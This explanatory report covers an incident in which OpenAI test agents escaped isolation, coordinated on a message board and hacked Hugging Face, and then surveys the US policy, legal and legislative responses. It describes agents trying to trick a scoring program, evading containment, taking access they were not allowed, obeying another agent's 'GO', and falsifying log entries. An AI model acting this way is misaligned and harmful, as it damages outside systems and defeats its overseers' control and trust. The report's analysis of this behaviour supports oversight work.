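An intruder at Hugging Face could therefore steal unreleased models or change public ones. A hospital that downloads a model to summarise patient records can't check the model's billions of numbers for a hidden change, so it has to trust the site to deliver the file the developer uploaded. The security company Rapid7 says models and datasets often behave like executable code, so a corrupted one could also attack the computer that opens it.

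OpenAI's agents broke into the site during a test in July 2026, and no person had told them to attack it.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It ran the agents on isolated virtual computers and switched off some of the safeguards its customers get, because it is hard to measure what a model can do if it refuses dangerous requests. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company now sells with safeguards.

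The first warning signs came in May. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents in training had begun leaving one another messages on a shared internal system, although they were supposed to work separately. Late that month, one of its teams saw an agent using the system this way and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test could continue.

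On 5 July, after the shared system had crashed, OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff took the system offline, blocked the routes they had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not realise that the agents had built a message board.

### The attack and its discovery

From 8 July, agents got around the controls that separated them from one another and from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

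Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system carried out the attack from start to finish, but the company didn't know which model the agents used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research network. While investigating the alert on 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models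 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, after an investigation with outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI had access to its own logs, models and affected servers, so it was by far the best placed to determine what the agents did, but it also decided what to disclose. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

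Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

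They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or how the behaviour had developed in training. The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. They also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

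Most transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that some of the attacking agents used, to analyse them. Its analysis contained errors and often reflected the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small experiments. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the main account is well supported because OpenAI's investigation and Hugging Face's logs agree on the course of the attack.

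### Why the agents attacked

In each ExploitGym task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. Some tasks may be impossible. Among the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Agents with such tasks searched for ways to cheat. Within hours of contacting one another, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it.

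Hugging Face had inferred a simpler motive. Its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), described the agents as looking for the test's solutions. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not their reasoning, so the METR explanation is better supported. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives both motives and reports that many agents continued the attack days after they had the right flag.

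The agents gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the flag. Any agent could have submitted the flag it already had and passed.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon joined the attack. A few declined. One agent paused because it had no authority to attack a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A human attacker could also exploit this behaviour, because an agent that accepts permission from another agent might also accept it from a stranger.

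### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets and gained full control of at least one server. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network, code storage and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had altered any public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. The attackers did change a private code repository on 13 July and proposed adding the change to the main version, but it never reached a release.

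The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI reported that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset on the site. An outsider could have found it there without hacking.

Agents also took control of a test application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and stored files in a user's account at a company OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Between 13 and 19 July, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data or products.

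OpenAI has not named Organization 1 or published the exact instructions, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that agents were told to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI also had Wijk and colleagues remove some details of how it trained and used the research model.

The public record of similar incidents may be incomplete too. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 cases. As IBTimes UK points out, this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

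### The other agent incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

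Other incidents involved Meta and Google models during tests by Irregular, the security firm that also tested GLM-5.3. Another involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint against OpenAI also cites incidents involving Australian government websites.

In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, as at Hugging Face, agents affected outside systems during testing. None of these incidents began with a foreign buyer or a thief obtaining a model. Anthropic had configured its tests incorrectly, whereas OpenAI's agents defeated controls meant to contain them. An outside firm was running the tests in the Meta and Google cases, so a developer that secures only its own computers may not prevent such incidents.

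The Hugging Face attack also stands out for the number of agents that worked together, although Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have built improvised message boards too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had counted 44 incidents involving major developers' agents by late July. Not all of them were break-ins, since the total includes cases where agents only faked results.

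### Would limits on access have helped?

Limits on foreign access would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because no foreign government, rival company or criminal took part in it and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model. The voluntary federal review probably wouldn't have covered that model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

The attack is still relevant to proliferation because the same skills would help someone break into a company. Much of the earlier evidence about AI hacking came from simulated networks without defenders. Hugging Face was a real company with automated detection, and the agents gained administrator access over a weekend, before the company stopped them. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

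An ordinary criminal might struggle to repeat the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, at a cost it hasn't published. The agents also sometimes disrupted one another's work. But a criminal could give every agent the same target from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents spent days trying to trick a scoring program before they turned to Hugging Face. OpenAI expects attackers to develop similar groups of agents and use them deliberately.

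#### The case for restricting access

OpenAI's later experiments support tighter limits on who can obtain a model's weights. When OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in some tests. Its filters for customers would also have flagged the hacking tasks. Anyone who stole the weights or downloaded an equally capable open model could run it without these protections.

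OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. If open models still lag by the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute measured, one about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol should appear by early 2027. But the research model carried out most of the attack, so an open model that matches Sol might not be able to repeat it.

The hundredfold drop is also less reassuring about deliberate misuse, such as a criminal telling an agent to attack, because it measures only how often agents attack outside systems without being asked to. To stop deliberate misuse, a provider has to rely more on its filters and on knowing its customers.

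Stricter filters can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. A ban on Chinese open models could therefore have slowed the response to an American company's mistake. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards, and recommended that companies choose and test a model for such work before they need it. Providers could also approve security teams in advance for less restricted access.

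#### The case for better security at the developers

The events of July more directly support improving developers' own security. OpenAI already had systems that monitored agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't using them on these tests. It later found that the current version of those systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A prompt response might then have prevented the break-in.

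California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between those agents, and points out that the agents used previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI could hardly have predicted each flaw, but by 5 July it knew that its agents had taken control of one of its systems, and it resumed the tests two days later.

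Better security at AI developers would also help limit proliferation. If AI agents inside a developer's network can gain administrator access to its research computers, a spy who gets into that network may be able to as well. OpenAI's response includes stricter control of its model weights and stronger isolation for its agents.

Researchers told Axios, however, that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI is therefore also changing how it trains models, for instance by rewarding them for stopping when a task is impossible.

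After the July attack, OpenAI told its staff to pause an agent's work if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. The new controls were tested on 20 September, when, according to California's complaint, another agent escaped its isolation during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in.

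## How did the White House and Congress respond to the attack?

After the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump asked AI companies to police themselves. Members of Congress proposed binding rules, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

Trump gave two main reasons for rejecting new rules, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He said slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage, and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI. The second reason doesn't fit the July attack, because nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face. In early September, American officials also urged other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI, as Sabin (2026) reported in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.

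### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told agencies to use for AI.) The companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

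- Internal controls to monitor models in training and in use, and to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team to check that the controls are working and to fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make the same check.
- An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The internal team could have made a difference in July, because people assigned to check the monitoring might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't using it on the tests that led to the attack. The outside auditor's effect is harder to judge because the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and how. None of the four layers covers distillation or the theft of model weights.

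The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. A company that broke its promises might still face some legal risk, because federal law forbids businesses to mislead consumers about their practices. A regulator would have to show that the public promise was deceptive.

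Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord allows for the four layers to be made law later. That may matter in 2027, because a president who has endorsed the measures as good practice would find it more awkward to veto a bill containing them.

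On 3 December, administration officials met the accord's signatories and announced target dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Nobody outside the companies could yet check whether the accord had changed how they test their agents.

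### The task force, the channel to Beijing and the FTC

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

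The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counted from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* notes that the charter also calls for a review of how the government learns about breaches and hacks involving AI. The review would be useful because officials apparently first heard of the July attack from its victim. But the task force is to consider how to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities", which give no agency a general power to make developers report incidents. Clayton has also stressed another goal, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

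The United States also announced a line for communicating with China about AI incidents, along with a continuing dialogue, on 25 September after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, Axios reported. If agents from an American test broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and the line could let Washington explain quickly. The two countries did not agree on rules for AI, and four days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing it. The next exchange was due by November, but no result was publicly known by early December.

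The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Unlike the task force, the FTC can take companies to court. Its chairman now helps lead both the inquiry and a task force meant to keep American AI ahead, which may make critics doubt how hard he will press the companies. By early December, the inquiry had produced no publicly known charges or findings.

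### The kill switch bill

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They had evidently prepared the bill before the attack became public, since the text published as the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The attack brought the bill attention, and the sponsors promoted it as urgent because of the attack.

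A bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Moran would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, according to Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

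The House bill would allow emergency shutdown orders after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with at least a set amount of computation. Defying a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

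A shutdown order probably would not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off their access, and the government can't order a company to stop something neither knows about. Tom's Hardware also describes the shutdown power as applying to deployed models, but most of the attacking agents used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The duty to report incidents might have been more useful, since OpenAI's staff had seen agents take over an internal system by 5 July, though it is unclear whether that episode would have counted as a reportable incident.

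A kill switch would also do nothing about stolen or downloaded weights. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 because closed models were already hacking other companies (Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### Standards for organisations that use agents

The next bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was aimed at organisations that deploy AI agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on 3 September. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, says they introduced it on 9 September.

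NIST would have a year to write standards for using agents securely. Organisations would keep a continuously updated inventory of their agents, verify what the agents do, and record their actions in logs that nobody can alter. Such logs would help investigators, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own entries.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would work to have civilian agencies apply them, and companies bidding for new federal contracts would be expected to meet them. OpenAI could therefore have ignored the standards in its own research unless a contract required otherwise. Hugging Face could have used an inventory to recognise an unfamiliar agent on its servers, but it would not have kept the agent out. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell security products that companies might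 buy to meet the standards.

Democratic Senator Mark Warner proposed that the FTC create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, Sabin reports. This vetting would help buyers choose a supplier, but an agent can also cause harm before it is sold, as happened in the July attack.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

A Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" the day after the accord. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

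Hawley argued that AI developers should be liable when their faulty products hurt somebody, as manufacturers are. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing laws on negligence and defective products might already apply, but he expected years of confusing court decisions. He suggested that Congress consider strict liability for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so this rule might not have covered it.

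Liability also works only if victims know who harmed them. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, urged companies and the government to publish more about what their models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become public. The July attack supports his point, because Hugging Face discovered and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. If the victim had been a small firm without good detection, the public might never have learned of the attack.

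Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted independent evaluation throughout a model's development, with closer monitoring during training and testing as well as after release. The evidence from July supports this approach more than a single review before launch. He also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. He said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in language they couldn't fully understand, and had no reliable way to monitor such a system. Legislation could give an auditor full access to a company's logs, but it couldn't solve the technical problem of interpreting that reasoning.

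Several senators feared that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, described policymakers as caught between the two dangers. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, whose government tightly controls the internet, would let uncontrolled agents loose in its economy.

Gallego's argument is plausible, although a government can control public use while its laboratories take risks in private. Competition also matters more for some rules than for others. An American developer could lose customers if it had to delay every release by two months, but reporting a break-in or isolating test agents would slow its research much less. Ernst's objection is therefore more persuasive against a general pause than against a duty to disclose incidents.

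Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described a human attacker's attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system directed the attacker towards the equipment network and tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, and he asked for a clearer federal point of contact during attacks. Utilities would need that help even if there were rules for AI developers, because attackers can also use models from companies outside American law.

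The hearing ended without agreement on what Congress should do next.

### Can anyone be prosecuted?

Ohm told the senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack would produce something like an indictment with a confession in it. But that replacement makes a great legal difference. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains the problem with using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

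To convict somebody under the CFAA, prosecutors must show that the defendant entered a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access allowed. They must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. This is straightforward when a person sends an agent to break into a bank, because the person intends the break-in and uses the agent as a tool. At OpenAI, no employee is known to have wanted agents to enter Hugging Face, and the instructions limited the agents to a specified flaw. Prosecutors can't charge the agents, because they are software.

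Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, said he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks as the law stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed. He said only the first company whose agents did this could claim ignorance, because after several incidents every developer knows what its agents may do.

Kajunju's argument gets stronger with each incident, but knowing that agents sometimes break into other companies is different from knowing that they are doing so now. Knowing only the general risk is closer to recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious risk, than to the knowledge that prosecutors have to prove. Bailey's reading therefore seems safer for the July attack. A company that saw agents inside another company's network and let them continue would be in a much weaker position.

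Civil law may offer another route. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's law on computer access. Liu reports that LASST did not seek damages but asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The state law also refers to knowing access, so the court may face a similar question about intent. California filed its own suit against OpenAI in November.

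An order like the one LASST wants would be binding, but only on one company. Regulators might do more by treating an agent's break-in as an unfair business practice, which some lawyers told Johnson the FTC could try. That approach focuses on how the company behaved towards the public and would largely avoid the question of criminal intent, though a court might not accept such a new use of the law.

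#### The Hawley–Murphy bill

In October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to close the gap in the CFAA. According to MeriTalk, it would apply parts of the CFAA to anyone who knowingly operates an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and the developer failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

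If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing about its agents' abilities, since it was measuring them. The case would have depended on its safeguards. Prosecutors could have cited the unused monitoring and the decision to resume tests on 7 July, while OpenAI could have cited its isolated computers and the previously unknown flaws the agents found. The Constitution forbids punishing past conduct under a new criminal law, so the bill could only affect later attacks.

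Courts would have to decide whose recklessness counts when an AI agent acts alone, since recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind. They would also have to decide whether a safeguard on an open-weight model is reasonable if users can easily remove it. If they ruled that it isn't, American companies might stop publishing models that are good at hacking. Foreign developers with no presence in the United States could continue, because prosecutors would have trouble reaching them.

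### The companies' own proposals

Hawley was also suspicious of the companies' requests for regulation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed mandatory third-party testing in response to the June executive order, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). OpenAI had asked for mandatory tests of the most powerful models. In September, Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he also said Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and Altman promised to do the same.

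An agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law unless the government protected it. Hawley told the hearing that he opposed giving the companies an antitrust exemption, letting them write the regulations, or allowing them to "collude" any further.

His suspicion is reasonable, because a company that is already ahead could gain from an agreed pause or from tests that its smaller competitors can't afford. But this doesn't make every proposal bad. A law requiring government tests of the leading developers would give them less control than an accord under which they meet to write their own standards. Embedded evaluators would also help if the company can't dismiss them for reporting something embarrassing.

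### Review before release

On 10 November, Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require a government review. Gottheimer had objected to the June order on the day Trump signed it, saying in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

According to MeriTalk, under the bill the Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials to write regulations for "covered foundation models". Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The tests under the June order cover only cyber abilities.

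Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March 2027 and wants to launch it on 15 March. The model is better at exploiting software flaws than any model on sale.

Under the June order, the company can submit the model for up to 30 days of testing, or skip it and launch on 15 March. If testers find a serious problem, they can ask the company to fix it but can't block the launch.

Now suppose Congress has passed the American AI Security Act and Commerce has finished its regulations. The company submits the model on 1 March, and the NSA has until 31 March to review it. The launch on 15 March can't go ahead unless the NSA finishes early. If the agency needs more time, it can extend the review once, to 30 April.

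If the NSA recommends a stronger filter against requests for attack code, for example on 20 April, the company would generally have to add it before release. If that takes two weeks, the model comes out on 4 May, about seven weeks late. But if the NSA has not completed the required process by 30 April, the company may release the model anyway. A substantial update in the summer would need another review, whereas the June order doesn't cover updates.

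Allowing developers to release a model if the government misses its deadline protects them from officials who never answer. But the government could lose its chance to intervene because it has too few testers, and reviews of the most complex models would be the most likely to run out of time. Critics of the original 90-day plan cited a rate of six new models in three months. At that rate, a 60-day review would leave the NSA with about four models to test at once, plus any substantial updates. Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

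This bill would address deliberate misuse more directly than it would address an incident like the July attack. A stronger filter could stop a criminal from using the new model, at least until somebody found a jailbreak. The bill probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's research model while the company was only testing it, because a company would have to meet the duty only before releasing or deploying a model.

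Congress has also had to work on this without a public version of the White House's existing review process. A September letter from several groups, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the administration to publish it so that legislators could use it when writing their own rules (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The criticism is fair because experience with the voluntary tests would help Congress judge whether 30 days is long enough.

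### An investigation board

In the House, Republican Morgan Luttrell introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, with Democrat Ritchie Torres as a co-sponsor. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would determine what caused major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. A majority of its members would have to vote to open each investigation.

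The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. The United States investigates plane crashes in a similar way. A separate board finds the cause, and the aviation regulator decides what to require. Engineers may speak more openly if the investigators aren't trying to punish them.

After the July attack, OpenAI decided which outsiders to invite and what part of the incident they could study. A federal board would choose its own cases and questions. It would still need access to private logs, so its usefulness would depend heavily on whether it could compel companies to provide them. Establishing the board by statute would also give it some permanence. An earlier body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was created under an executive order, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were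 investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

### The reworked FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the broadest of these bills. It began before the attack as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft covered frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It required audits twice a year and set penalties of up to $1 million a day.

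The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. House Democrats objected within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. The leaders of their commission on AI, including Lieu and Gottheimer, said the draft couldn't be a basis for productive dialogue. Lieu and Gottheimer later sponsored narrower bills.

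Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies training frontier models would have to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. The government would license competing organisations to do the reviews and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, supports the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

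Competition might encourage reviewers to develop better methods, but they might also compete to be the easiest to satisfy. The power to revoke licences is meant to prevent lenient reviews. It would work best if officials learned about a bad review from a small incident, which is one reason the reporting duty matters.

Representative Subramanyam wanted the bill to include containment rules, and after the attack he pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By then, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

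In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and was prepared to advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would expand incident reporting and add audits of systems that help build new AI models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

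The table compares the six bills. None had become law by early December.

| Bill | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; the duty to keep a switch applies beforehand | Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a qualifying model | Ability to slow or shut down the model; incident reports | Homeland Security, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order | Introduced 23 July |
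| Stop Rogue AI Act | Use of AI agents | Federal civilian agencies and bidders for new contracts; voluntary for others | Inventory of agents, checks and secure logs | CISA for agencies; contracting officials for bidders | Introduced 9 September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by an agent | Operators and developers of agents | Reasonable safeguards; liability for damage | Federal prosecutors; federal and state attorneys general | Announced in October |
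| American AI Security Act | Planned release, or deployment after a substantial change | Developers of covered models | NSA review, and generally adoption of its recommendations | NSA reviews under Commerce rules | Introduced 10 November; in committee |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Major cyber incident and a majority vote of the board | No company bound by the findings | Investigation and recommendations | Nobody; the board has no enforcement power | Introduced |
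| FRONTIER Act | Training a frontier model | Frontier developers | Public information, risk plans, incident reports and outside review | Federal government, using licensed reviewers | Introduced 23 July; being rewritten |

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When they take control in January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They will also be able to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for testimony or documents. Altman was free to decline Hawley's invitation in September, but he would find it much harder to refuse a subpoena. Democrats have promised to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

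Legislation will take longer. Sponsors will have to reintroduce all six bills in the new Congress. Democrats could pass the reworked FRONTIER Act in the House without Republican votes, even if about 40 of their own members voted no. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Rewriting the bill without Obernolte may make those votes harder to get.

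Trump can also veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need at least 31 more votes in the House and eleven Republicans in the Senate. Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of the annual defence bill. Adding AI rules to a bill he needs, such as the next defence bill, would give Congress more leverage than sending him the rules separately.

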